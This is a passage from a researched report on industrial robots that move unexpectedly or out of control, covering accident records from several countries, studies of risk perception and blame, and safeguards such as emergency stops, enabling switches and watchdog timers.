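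| Connected equipment malfunctioned during programming or testing | 3 |
| Person approached the robot carelessly | 2 |
| Other | 2 |

Kawaguchi and colleagues attributed about half of these 18 cases to faults in the robot itself. The first four rows add up to ten cases, which is consistent with that figure if the robot was at fault in all ten. This is the strongest evidence in any of the records that uncontrolled movement is a common danger, but the sample is very small. Even if the 18 cases were a random selection, the true share could be from about 31% to 78%. Malfunctions also include faults other than uncontrolled movement, such as dropping a part.

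The researchers then built a fault tree, in which they treated an injury as a transfer of energy from the robot to a person, caused by some combination of unsafe conditions and unsafe acts. They concluded that a worker was at risk whenever they were in the danger zone and the robot's drives had power, even if the robot was not faulty.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also compared robots with cranes. A crane's danger zone can overlap the area where people work, but somebody is directing the crane, so accidents come from mistakes in operating it or handling the load. A robot's danger zone is the space through which its arm moves without a person directing it, whether the robot is faulty or working properly. A programmed movement can surprise a worker with their back to the arm as much as an uncontrolled one, and Kawaguchi and colleagues noted that even a slow arm can trap somebody who does not see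 it coming.

A Swedish survey from the same period makes it possible to estimate a rate. Between January 1976 and June 1978, members of the steelworkers' union had 15 accidents with about 270 robots:

270 robots × 2.5 years ÷ 15 accidents = 45 robot-years per accident

Presses, the most dangerous machines in Japanese factories, caused one accident per 50 machine-years. Kawaguchi and colleagues remarked that robots appeared more dangerous than presses by these figures, but warned that the robot and press figures came from countries with different conditions. Helander and Karwan later repeated the comparison without mentioning that the presses were Japanese.

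The difference between the robots' accident rate and the presses' is too small to matter. At the presses' rate, the Swedish robots would have caused 13.5 accidents instead of 15. With so few accidents, the true rate for robots could have been anywhere from one accident in 27 robot-years to one in 80. The Swedish investigators concluded that accidents were rare.

Kawaguchi and colleagues listed four typical kinds of robot accident: people walking up to a running robot, blows from a robot that malfunctioned, blows after somebody pressed the wrong button, and cuts from a tool on the robot's hand. Only the malfunctions could be cases of a robot running out of control, and their summary does not give the number of malfunctions.

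### Unexpected movements that followed a command

In 1987, the Associated Press' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* reported an official count of ten deaths in nine years. Six of the workers died when robots moved unexpectedly, for example by turning left instead of right, and crushed them. One man was repairing an arm when it shot upward and hit him.

Some of these robots may well have run out of control. But the Labour Ministry official described the ten cases together as robots that malfunctioned or that people operated incorrectly, and pressing the wrong button can make an arm move left instead of right. Another person may also have intended a movement that the victim did not expect.

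Two of the accidents that Kawaguchi and colleagues describe happened this way. In one, a worker stepped into a welding robot's work area to explain the machine to two colleagues, and an operator pressed the start button without checking that the area was clear. In the other, a worker disconnected a machine tool from its robot, adjusted the tool and switched the connection back on. This sent the signal that restarted the paused robot behind him, and its arm extended and crushed him against the machine. Sanderson and colleagues describe four early Japanese deaths, but at least two of them are probably these same accidents, so the literature probably contains fewer independent cases than it appears to.

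Usually, the robot is working correctly when it injures someone. Suppose a casting lies crooked in a press and the robot is waiting for a sensor to signal that the casting is in place. A worker reaches in and straightens it, not realizing that this will start the robot. The sensor signals that the casting is in place, the robot starts its next movement, and the arm breaks the worker's wrist.

It is hard to tell by looking at a stopped robot whether it could start moving again. Kawaguchi and colleagues distinguished seven kinds of stop, including an emergency stop, a pause, the end of a job and a wait for a signal. A robot that is waiting for a signal, or holding a position as part of its program, is still in automatic mode and can move again without anybody pressing a button. It may look the same as one that has finished its job.

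The best evidence on how often unexpected machine movements involve a fault comes from Swedish studies summarised in *Moving parts of machines*, in the International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia. The studies cover automated machines in general, including robots. The "unexpected start" of a machine part caused the injury in 84% of 177 accidents. Technical failure was the direct source of the injuring energy in only about one-tenth of cases, for instance when a machine moved while in its stop position. Unexpected starts appear far more common than technical failures, though the two figures may come from different sets of accidents.

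The estimate at the start of this section is based on that tenth. It could be too high, because a technical failure can release energy without causing a runaway, or too low, because a brief electrical disturbance may leave no evidence.

Technical problems played some part in 75 to 85% of the accidents. Usually a part jammed or a component wore out, and someone went in to deal with it. Researchers looked closely at 28 accidents with a technical cause and traced only two to a programming error and one to electromagnetic interference. In 17 of the 28, the fault had gone unrepaired for some time. Breakdowns therefore seem to injure people mainly because someone comes within reach of the machine to fix it, and much less often because the fault makes the machine move. Repairing recurrent jams would prevent injuries even in a factory whose robots never ran out of control.

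More recent studies confirm that robots often surprise people, but do not establish why. *Identifying human robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* sorted 303 accident reports into seven patterns, and "unexpected activation" accounted for more than 60% of accidents. Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, analysed 262 reports and found that workers' misjudgement of whether a robot was active occurred alongside nine kinds of robot error. However, they count missing guards and the lack of a protective stop as robot errors, so a robot can have an "error" while moving exactly as programmed.

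### American and Korean records since 1992

Larger collections of accidents can be used to set rough upper limits on the share of runaways. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in a national register. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classified 369 Korean accidents from 2009 to 2019. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 insurance claims. Each study has a category that should include most runaways, along with many other accidents.

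| Study | Category | Share of cases | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | Robot moving under its own power hit the victim | 78% | Robots following their programs |
| Lee and colleagues | Maloperation, faulty correction or breakdown | 17% | Workers' operating mistakes |
| Suresh and colleagues | Equipment or an object struck or trapped the worker | 41% | Dropped parts and normal robot movements |

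Layne used "under its own power" to separate cases in which a robot hit someone from other accidents, such as a fall during maintenance. A robot in the middle of a normal cycle also moves under its own power, so the 78% figure does not show whether anyone had commanded the movement.

Layne summarises earlier American investigations of such deaths. In one case, a worker was on top of a robot looking for maintenance tools when the moulding machine it served began its automatic cycle. In another, a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started up again and crushed the worker. Nobody had properly shut down and locked off either machine.

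The Korean figure is the most informative of the three because Lee and colleagues classified accidents by cause. They attributed 237 accidents to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which someone entered a dangerous place, and 132 to unsafe conditions. The 17% in the table represents 61 of the accidents attributed to unsafe conditions. Another 42 in that group have no stated category, and if all of them were also runaways, the share would rise to 28%.

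Even that isn't a firm limit. If a worker enters a running cell and the robot then malfunctions, the worker's behaviour and the robot's condition both contribute, but the classification allows only one direct cause. An investigator who chooses the worker's behaviour leaves a possible runaway out of the count. Lee and colleagues also use "maloperation" for both workers' mistakes and robots' malfunctions, so the 17% could be too high.

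Ordinary accidents like the dropped casting are rare in the Korean data too. Flying objects, such as parts or tools that came loose from a robot, caused only 12 of the 369 accidents, while robots trapped or crushed people in 191 and collided with them in 134. The typical robot injury therefore happens at a known crushing point, on a machine that the victim wrongly believed would stay still, rather than through a dropped part or a runaway arm.

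Many robot accidents happen during maintenance. At least 24 of the 41 American victims died while somebody was doing maintenance on the robot, and in 12 of the 17 cases with details, the job was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In Korea, 43% of the accidents occurred during maintenance. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012), in *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis*, found that Japanese robot accidents most commonly happened after somebody entered the robot's area for maintenance or inspection. A maintenance accident can also be a runaway, since the technician may have gone in because the robot was moving erratically.

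The Ohio claims include minor injuries, and many have little to do with a moving robot. At least 202 of the 1,076 involved a robot with its power off. In another 352, the reviewers could not tell whether the power was on. Workers strained themselves in 222 cases, for instance by lifting robot parts or loading the machine, and slipped, tripped or fell in 114. In 165 cases, the worker bumped into an object or equipment.

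Falls were also expensive, at an average of 21,498 dollars per claim, about four times as much as injuries from contact with objects and equipment. A company that considered only arms moving out of control would overlook some of its most expensive robot accidents.

### What the records leave out

American injury statistics had no separate code for robots during these years, let alone for loss of control, so Layne searched written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". She believes the search missed some deaths. The descriptions were often short, and only 53% of those found from the first half of the period specified the type of robot, compared with 91% from the second half. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 severe American accidents between 2015 and 2022 and called for more structured and detailed accounts.

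A code for robots would make the cases easier to find, but it would not identify those in which a robot ran out of control. To identify them, each injury report would have to include what the robot was supposed to be doing, what set it moving and whether anybody had tried to stop it. An inspector could get the first two from the controller's log, if somebody saved it before restarting the machine.

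Researchers also disagree about what a robot is. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish series of 36 robot accidents, 28 of which involved machines that handled parts. Helander and Karwan describe the same 28 machines as "manual manipulators" and doubt that the results apply to robots. If they are right, some of the accidents counted as robot accidents could have involved machines that a person was steering throughout.

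Most of the evidence concerns robots fixed to the floor. Mobile robots account for 7 of the 41 American deaths, 23 of the 77 severe accidents and only 64 of the Ohio claims. In the severe accidents, mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet, while stationary ones often amputated fingers. Layne thought most of the fatal cases involved traditional industrial robots, so these cases offer little guidance on learned controllers. The sources cover people at work, so they would not normally include a restaurant customer knocked over by a robot.

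The records mostly omit near misses, including runaways that hurt nobody. Kawaguchi and colleagues reproduced a list of robot troubles from one Japanese car factory. One arm swung in the wrong direction during a training session, another leapt up during ordinary work, and a third shot out when somebody switched on the power. The factory had more than ten such sudden movements a year, which it attributed to faulty valves, position encoders and circuit boards, as well as human mistakes. Robots of that time were generally unreliable. In a trade magazine's survey, 75% of the answers put the average time between failures at less than 1,000 hours, about six months of single-shift work.

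Uncontrolled robot movements were fairly common in at least one factory, but they may have rarely injured anyone because people were usually out of reach. Modern robots are probably more reliable, though injury records alone cannot show by how much.

Most of the studies could not calculate a rate because they lacked a measure of exposure, such as the number of robots or the hours people spent near them. Ohio's annual claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the firms, and most very large employers insure themselves outside the system. *機能安全活用実践マニュアル ロボットシステム編* (2018), a manual from Japan's industrial safety association, JISHA, reports that robot accidents there fell to about 30 a year, but it does not give a rate either.

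Robot-related deaths in the United States stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years from 1992 to 2017. Over roughly the same time, annual robot installations in factories worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If the number of robots in American factories also grew strongly, the risk of death per robot fell. That would mean robots had become safer overall, but the improvement could be due to better fences as much as better controllers.

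A fence can greatly reduce how often a runaway robot endangers workers. Suppose a robot runs away once in 10,000 hours, and workers are within its reach only 1% of the time because of a fence. The robot will then run away while someone is within reach once in a million hours. If the company removes the fence and people work beside the robot half the time, this will happen once in 20,000 hours, or 50 times as often, even though the robot is just as reliable. Injury rates from fenced robots therefore can't be applied directly to machines that move among people.

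## Studies of why uncontrolled machines frighten people

Runaway robots probably cause only about one robot injury in ten, but people may fear them more than the crushing points and sudden restarts that cause most of the others. Surveys show that people dread hazards they cannot escape by their own skill, and participants in experiments found robots that could ignore commands more threatening than obedient ones. Both findings suggest that a machine out of control frightens people more than one that merely breaks, although none of these studies compared the two directly. The evidence conflicts on whether experts' concern rests on the same feelings.

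### Chosen risks and dreaded ones

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to infer which risks Americans accepted. He estimated that people would accept about 1,000 times as much risk from an activity they chose, such as skiing, as from one that others imposed on them. Many of the risks he classed as voluntary are also ones that a person can influence, as a skier does by choosing the slope and the speed. The method's weakness is that people may put up with a risk they don't find acceptable, for example by working beside an unfenced robot because they need the job.

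In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people about risks directly. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated that study with 75 Americans in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). Thirty-three of them ranked 30 activities and technologies by the risk of dying from them, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. All 75 then rated each hazard on nine seven-point scales. One scale measured how far a person could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence", and another measured whether people could think about the risk calmly or had a gut-level dread of it.

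The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. It reduced the nine scales to two dimensions, which Slovic called dread risk and unknown risk. Hazards high in dread risk tend to be frightening, deadly and hard to escape, and to kill many people at once. In the newer data, the control scale had a correlation of −0.88 with the dread dimension. In the 1978 data it was only −0.24, and control was grouped mainly with unfamiliar and involuntary risks. Later studies by Slovic's group also placed uncontrollability under dread, so the link is common but does not appear in every dataset.

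The ratings of seven of the 30 hazards show that dread and perceived risk can differ.

| Hazard | Avoidable by skill (1–7) | Dread (1–7) | Perceived risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 2.2 | 5.3 | 64 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.7 | 4.5 | 34 |
| Surgery | 2.7 | 4.6 | 45 |
| Motor vehicles | 4.4 | 2.6 | 50 |
| Handguns | 4.9 | 4.4 | 77 |
| Smoking | 5.0 | 2.7 | 56 |
| Power mowers | 5.5 | 2.1 | 30 |

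Across all 30 hazards, the correlation between avoidability and dread was −0.70, so people tended to dread the hazards they thought they could not avoid. But they hardly considered those hazards deadlier. The correlation between avoidability and perceived risk was about −0.16 in the published averages, and it almost disappears when nuclear power is excluded. In the 1978 study, the same correlation was −0.04.

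When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight characteristics constant, people even gave higher risk scores to the hazards they thought they could control, by nearly 15 points for each point on the control scale. That result deserves some caution because the study had only 30 hazards, and the characteristics overlapped so much that a statistical model can't easily separate their effects. The same overlap makes it hard to know whether lack of control causes dread at all. Hazards that people could not control also tended to be involuntary and to kill many people at once, whereas a runaway robot arm usually hurts one person.

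The control scale also measured something slightly different from loss of control. It rated whether the person at risk could avoid harm, much like the avoidance rating in machinery standards, and not whether the operators could still stop the machine. Surgery scored 2.7 because the patient can do nothing, although the surgeon is normally in full control. Airline passengers are in the same position on an ordinary flight. They have no control over the aircraft before or after its computers push the nose down, so if their fear rises at that moment, the cause must be something else, such as the danger itself or the sight of a pilot who cannot help.

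### What experts count as risk

*Rating the Risks*, an early study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, compared how experts, students and members of two civic organisations ranked 30 risks. The students and one of the organisations ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, the other organisation ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it much lower. The experts considered electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than the other groups did.

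The researchers had estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' risk scores correlated so closely with these estimates that the researchers thought the experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. The public's scores correlated with them only moderately. However, the experts rated the hazards on the nine scales much as everyone else did. They agreed that nuclear power was uncontrollable, but their risk scores were not related to control or to any of the other eight characteristics.

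This may reflect training more than temperament. As *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* explains, several technical fields define risk as the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the deaths it would cause. One of its examples is a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year:

50,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year

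An expert who uses this definition can rate the meltdown as a small risk and still be horrified by it. We cannot tell from the survey whether the experts were horrified, because the dread scale concerned how people in general react to a hazard, and an expert could give nuclear power the top score without dreading it personally.

The two groups may have differed for a reason other than control. Almost 40% of the lay respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, while an official safety study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. *Rating the Risks* concludes that this fear of disaster explained most or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll.

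Later reviewers doubted that experts and the public differ as much as the early work suggested. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) examined nine studies and found little evidence that experts judged risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the newer ones the experts also differed from the public in social background, which itself affects risk judgements.

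Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argued that researchers had measured dread badly and that it explained little. According to Sjöberg, experts perceive risks much as the public does, except that they judge a risk to be drastically smaller if they are responsible for managing it. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes experts on nuclear waste and radiation who rated nuclear hazards as low, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did.

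But experts sometimes worry more about a hazard than the public does. In *Risk Perceptions*, Ann Bostrom describes a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from around the same time, the public was much less worried about indoor air pollution and ranked chemical waste and water pollution first.

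If Sjöberg is right, an engineer responsible for a robot cell might worry less about a runaway than the workers do, perhaps because the engineer knows the safeguards or is overconfident. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students used a fault tree to estimate how often various faults would stop a car from starting. Some students' trees left out the branches for the starter, the ignition and mischief. These students should have raised the share of "all other problems" from 8% to 47% to account for the missing branches, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly when the experiment was repeated. An engineer whose hazard analysis omits a runaway could underrate that risk in the same way.

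None of these studies asked safety engineers or roboticists whether they find a runaway machine more alarming than a worn gripper or a known crushing point, so they do not directly support the claim that experts find loss of control more alarming. The closest evidence is the Nordic test of risk ratings, but its results were mixed and nobody asked the assessors how they felt.

### Robots that can ignore a command

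Researchers cannot isolate the effect of control by surveying people about existing hazards, because hazards such as nuclear power and lawnmowers also differ in many other ways. In an experiment, they can show people similar robots and change only what those people believe about who is in charge. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands.

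Viewers of the supposedly autonomous robots found robots in general more threatening, had more negative attitudes toward them, and were more opposed to robotics research. The researchers distinguished "realistic" threats (to jobs, resources and safety) from threats to human identity and distinctiveness. Both kinds helped explain the negative attitudes, but realistic threats often explained more.

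This is the best experimental evidence that machines seem more threatening when people cannot command them, but it has two weaknesses when applied to runaway machines. First, realistic threats include unemployment, so the viewers may have worried more about their wages than about being hit. Second, the video's description combined autonomy with disobedience. A robot that disregards a command because it has selected another action may be working as its makers intended. The frozen sensor gave the arm no additional autonomy, and no viewers saw a robot with that kind of fault.

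In a laboratory study by Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), *Stay back, clever thing!*, 125 people met a virtual reality character that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing their personality. Control over the situation and attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and people who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. These are correlations, so it is also possible that people who found the character unnerving for some other reason then felt less in control.

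Some of the unease about autonomous machines is unrelated to whether anyone can stop them. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues had people read short descriptions of a new generation of robots. Robots that could plan ahead and exercise self-control seemed eerier than robots that were mere tools, and robots that could feel seemed eerier still, even though a capacity for feeling would not make a robot harder to switch off.

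People also give up control willingly when little depends on it. Chanseau (2019) studied a household robot that did four tasks. Participants felt more in control when the robot was semi-autonomous, but they still preferred it to carry biscuits automatically. They did not want it to choose the date of a doctor's appointment, which they considered the most critical task, because that made them feel infantilised. Unlike a technician beside a runaway arm, they could choose how much control to hand over. Having that choice may matter more to people than how much control they have at a given moment, as Starr's work on voluntary risks would suggest.

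### Speed, surprise and startle

The threat people report after watching a video may differ from what they feel beside a moving arm. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction*, 56 people shared a virtual table with a robot arm. They moved blue objects to one tray while the robot moved red ones to another, and the objects were placed so that their paths crossed. After each trial, participants rated their surprise and fear from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much").

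| Arm speed | Average surprise | Average fear |
|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees per second | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 120 degrees per second | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| 180 degrees per second | 1.65 | 1.67 |

Both ratings rose with speed but stayed close to the bottom of the scale even for the fastest arm. They also fell as people completed more trials. The slowest arm barely frightened anyone, though it moved at 60 degrees per second, the same speed as the arm with the frozen sensor in the worked example. Speed alone therefore does not seem to make a runaway machine frightening.

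The participants knew that the virtual arm could not hurt them, and it always worked correctly. An arm that suddenly left its path might have produced much higher ratings, but the experiment did not include one. The arm's speed made no significant difference to how fast people moved their hands or finished the task. If workers behave in the same way, a little fear will not make them more careful.

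A robot can endanger people by surprising them, even if it never touches them. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied the involuntary movements people make when a robot startles them, such as jerking a shoulder or pulling back the head. These movements could injure a worker who is holding a knife or standing beside another machine. In the experiment, 29 people took a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. The arm then approached and stopped between 0 and 25 centimetres from the tablet, the first time without warning. Two people examined the videos for signs of startle and surprise.

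The researchers used the results to limit the robot's speed according to its distance from the person. In a test with 11 people, this prevented involuntary movements in five out of six cases. The robot was under full control throughout these experiments, so an unexpected programmed movement can startle someone as a runaway machine would.

### Who gets the blame

Whom people blame for an accident also depends on who seemed to be in control. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* describes a study in which researchers showed 164 people several scenarios of workplace accidents involving a person and a robot. Participants usually blamed the person if the person was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot if it was autonomous and the person was only monitoring it. Doug Gillan, a psychologist who worked on the study, called the finding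 "somewhat intuitive" but said it could make holding staff accountable harder for employers.

The study is only indirect evidence about fear, because a person can blame a robot without being afraid of it. It does suggest that people treat an autonomous robot as a cause in its own right, not just a tool. This can hinder safety if it draws attention away from whoever left out a guard or ignored a fault.

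In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of the two made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The researchers therefore expected the public to underreact to faults in automated cars.

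Other experiments suggest that people react too strongly. In *Machines versus humans* (2019), Liu, Du and Xu found that people considered a crash more severe if it involved a self-driving car than if a person was driving, even when someone else had caused it. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu estimated that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. These findings are compatible with the research on blame, since someone can be more upset by a crash and still blame the inattentive person behind the wheel.

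Part of the stronger reaction may come from a sense of betrayal. Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in *Betrayal Aversion*, studied safety products that cause the very harm they should prevent, such as an airbag that kills the driver. Suppose a driver in a serious crash has a 2% chance of dying with one airbag, and a 1% chance with another, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag itself. The second is safer, with a total risk of 1.01%. Yet when Koehler and Gershoff offered people similar choices for airbags, smoke alarms and vaccines, most preferred the more dangerous product to avoid the extra 0.01% risk. When that extra risk was unrelated to betrayal, most chose the safer product.

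The Qantas dives were a betrayal of this sort, because software that should have protected the aircraft from a stall pitched it down and threw passengers against the ceiling. This could explain why such an accident seems worse than one in which a worn part does equal damage. The explanation wouldn't apply to every runaway machine, since some, such as a robot arm that moves castings, are not safety products. An ordinary breakdown can also be a betrayal, as when a worn seat belt snaps.

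### An ordinary industrial accident

In 2015, a robot killed a 22-year-old worker who was setting it up at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, and the story made headlines around the world. Ryan Calo, a law professor who studies robots, explained in Popular Science's *You Shouldn't Be Afraid Of That Killer Volkswagen Robot* that such deaths were relatively common and that industrial robots killed about one person a year in the United States. The national register mentioned earlier implies about 1.6 a year, which doesn't change his point. Factory robots repeat the same movements and usually cannot tell what they are gripping, so factories mark out danger zones and keep people out of them. On this view, a death inside the zone is an industrial accident like many others.

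Calo also worried that fear of robots could lead to more deaths. A driverless car might be 20 times safer than a human driver and still have to choose between hitting a grocery cart and hitting a stroller. If it hit the stroller, the headline about a robot that killed a baby to save groceries could set the technology back ten years. Far more people might die because of the delay than died in the crash, because people would keep driving more dangerous cars.

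Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers that ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. People's estimates of how often each cause of death occurred matched the newspapers' coverage, even after accounting for the true frequencies. The researchers pointed out that newspapers might also be responding to what their readers already cared about. Either way, a rare but widely reported robot death is easy to remember, and people tend to judge memorable events as more frequent.

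But Calo expected future robots to behave in useful but surprising ways that their programmers had not foreseen. He thought the resulting accidents would be of a different kind and less likely to involve a mistake by the victim. This is close to the usual reply to sceptics, that avoidability is a real part of risk. Engineers record it on risk graphs, and people who fear a machine they cannot dodge or stop are responding to the same fact.

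The reply is right about a single event, but it can lead people to count avoidability twice. Suppose a crushing point and a runaway machine each kill one worker in 100,000 a year. Those figures already reflect how often people escape, so the runaway machine isn't a greater danger to the workforce just because its victims had less chance of getting away.

Avoidability can still matter for an individual worker. Suppose half the workers always lock the machine off before reaching in, which cuts their risk of dying at the crushing point to one in a million. The other half then have a risk of 19 in a million, and the average is still one in 100,000, or 10 in a million. If care makes no difference to the runaway, a careful worker is ten times as likely to die from it as from the crushing point and has good reason to fear it more. A careless worker is nearly twice as likely to die from the crushing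 point as from the runaway.

Most workers probably think they are more careful than their coworkers. Slovic and colleagues report that the great majority of people consider themselves better drivers than average and less likely than average to be harmed by the products they use. Each trip or shift without an accident seems to confirm this belief. A worker who holds it will worry too little about a crushing point, whatever they feel about a runaway machine.

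## Safeguards that stop or contain a runaway machine

Something outside the faulty control loop has to stop a runaway machine. Safeguards can cut the motor's power, stop the machine when its controller stops sending signals, limit how far or how forcefully it can move, or switch to a simpler controller. Each safeguard works against only some runaways. Most also rely on the machine being harmless without power, which is not true of a drone in flight or a robot balancing on two legs.

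The arm with the frozen position sensor is a useful test case.

| Safeguard | What it does to the control loop | Does it stop the arm? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop that cuts power | Separates the motor from its power | Yes, if someone presses it in time |
| Enabling switch | Allows motion only while a worker holds it correctly | Yes, if the worker reacts in time |
| Watchdog timer | Stops the machine when the controller goes silent | No, because the controller keeps sending commands |
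| Speed limiter | Stops the motor above a set speed | Only if it has its own sensor |
| Mechanical block on the joint | Limits how far the joint can turn | Yes, when the arm reaches the block |
| Fence | Keeps people out of reach | No, but the arm can't hit anyone |
| Monitor with a fallback controller | Takes command away from the main controller | Only if it has its own sensor |

### Three categories of stop

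Engineers sort stops by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the power goes off at once and brakes halt the machine. In a category 1 stop, the motor slows the machine under control and then the power goes off. A category 2 stop is the same as category 1, except that the power stays on.

A category 0 stop is the most reliable way to stop the runaway arm because it doesn't depend on the controller. But DGUV warns that it wears out the brakes, which makes later stops less safe. A category 1 stop spares the brakes, but it relies on drive electronics that are normally unsuitable for safety functions. If the electronics fail just as someone opens the cell gate, the arm could coast or even speed up. DGUV considers this unlikely because the same electronics run the arm all day, so a fault would probably show up during production.

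Many machines guard against a failure to stop with a timer that cuts the power when the stop should be over. Some newer machines check throughout the stop that the arm is slowing down. Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre per second should stop in half a second, but its electronics fail and it accelerates by 2 metres per second every second. With only the timer, it travels 75 centimetres before the power goes off. Brakes that slow it by 4 metres per second every second then take another 50 centimetres to stop it, for a total of 125. If the machine detects the error after a twentieth of a second and brakes then, the total is about 20 centimetres.

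Stopping distance also varies in a robot that is working properly. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* plots stopping time and distance against the arm's speed, using the arm extension with the longest stop, and has separate graphs for different loads. A factory that measured the distance with an empty gripper could therefore place its fence or light curtain too close to the robot.

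A safeguard triggers a protective stop, for example when someone opens a gate or breaks a light beam. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 robot standard requires performance level d for protective stops by default, but only c for emergency stops. Jeff Fryman, then head of standards at the Robotic Industries Association, explained the reasoning in Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* (2002). Someone who presses an emergency stop has already noticed a problem, but a person who walks through a light curtain may not know that there is any danger, or that the curtain has failed.

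### Switches that a worker has to hold

A technician who programs a robot from inside its fence needs a different safeguard, because the gate is open and the arm has to move. The arm moves only while the technician presses a hold-to-run button and also holds an enabling switch, which permits movement but must not start it.

The older type of enabling switch has two positions and stops the robot only when the technician lets go. Fryman wrote that many people instinctively grip harder when they are in danger, so the robot would keep moving. A three-position switch allows movement only in its middle position and stops the robot if the hand opens or clenches. DGUV notes that all industrial robots built since February 2007 must use this type.

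The switch also has to be comfortable, because programming can take all day. Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues describe two designs in *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*. Both need about 3 newtons to hold, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. Squeezing hard enough to stop the robot takes about 15 newtons on one and 25 on the other. If the holding and stopping forces were too close, tired technicians would keep stopping the robot by accident.

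Miyauchi and colleagues worked for a company that makes these switches, and neither they nor Fryman report how many people clench. But the case for the third position does not depend on the exact share. Even if only one technician in ten clenches, a two-position switch would fail to stop the machine for that person in an emergency.

Both types leave gaps. DGUV points out that the hold-to-run button does not need a fail-safe circuit. If a fault leaves its signal on, the arm can start as soon as the technician squeezes the enabling switch. According to Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions*, letting go of the enabling button on one robot arm stops the movement but leaves the power on and the brakes released. This resembles a category 2 stop, so something has to check that the arm stays still.

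Saito, Hoshi and colleagues (2015), in *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots*, built a device that detects unintended movement without using the robot's own position sensor. They linked one joint of a small robot to a screw, and brakes locked the screw whenever the robot was supposed to stand still. If the joint moved anyway, it pressed against one of two three-position enabling switches, which cut the drive power. In tests, the device detected movement in either direction within 0.4 millimetres. It was demonstrated on only one joint, but it would catch an arm that started to creep because its position sensor had frozen.

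### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer counts down and stops the machine if the count reaches zero. The controller regularly sends a message that restarts the count, so a crashed computer or a broken radio link triggers the stop. The walking robot's designers added this kind of timer to its leg controller.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard for lost connections on a two-legged Unitree G1 robot that carried small cubes along a conveyor. They broke the connection in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point or disconnecting its antenna, and tried each three times. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but with so few trials, the true rate of falling could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

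Designers have to choose how long the watchdog waits before stopping the machine. Suppose a controller sends 20 messages a second and the radio loses one in 100 at random. A watchdog that reacts to two missing messages in a row would stop the machine needlessly about seven times an hour. If it waits for four, needless stops fall to about one every 1,400 hours, and a robot walking at 1.2 metres per second travels only 12 centimetres further before the watchdog reacts. Real interference comes in bursts, so the improvement would be smaller.

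A watchdog timer detects when a controller stops sending messages, but it does not detect errors in a controller that keeps sending them. It therefore does not stop a runaway arm whose controller is still running and sending its messages on time. Michael Barr described a similar weakness in Toyota's throttle software.

### Limits on speed, force and space

A speed limiter can catch a runaway arm if it measures speed independently of the robot's main position sensor. Saito and colleagues fitted their robot with a toothed disk that turned as the robot moved, and sensors beside the disk measured how fast the teeth passed. If the main position sensor froze, the disk would still turn. The disk's sensors could also fail, but the arm would run away unnoticed only if both systems were faulty at once.

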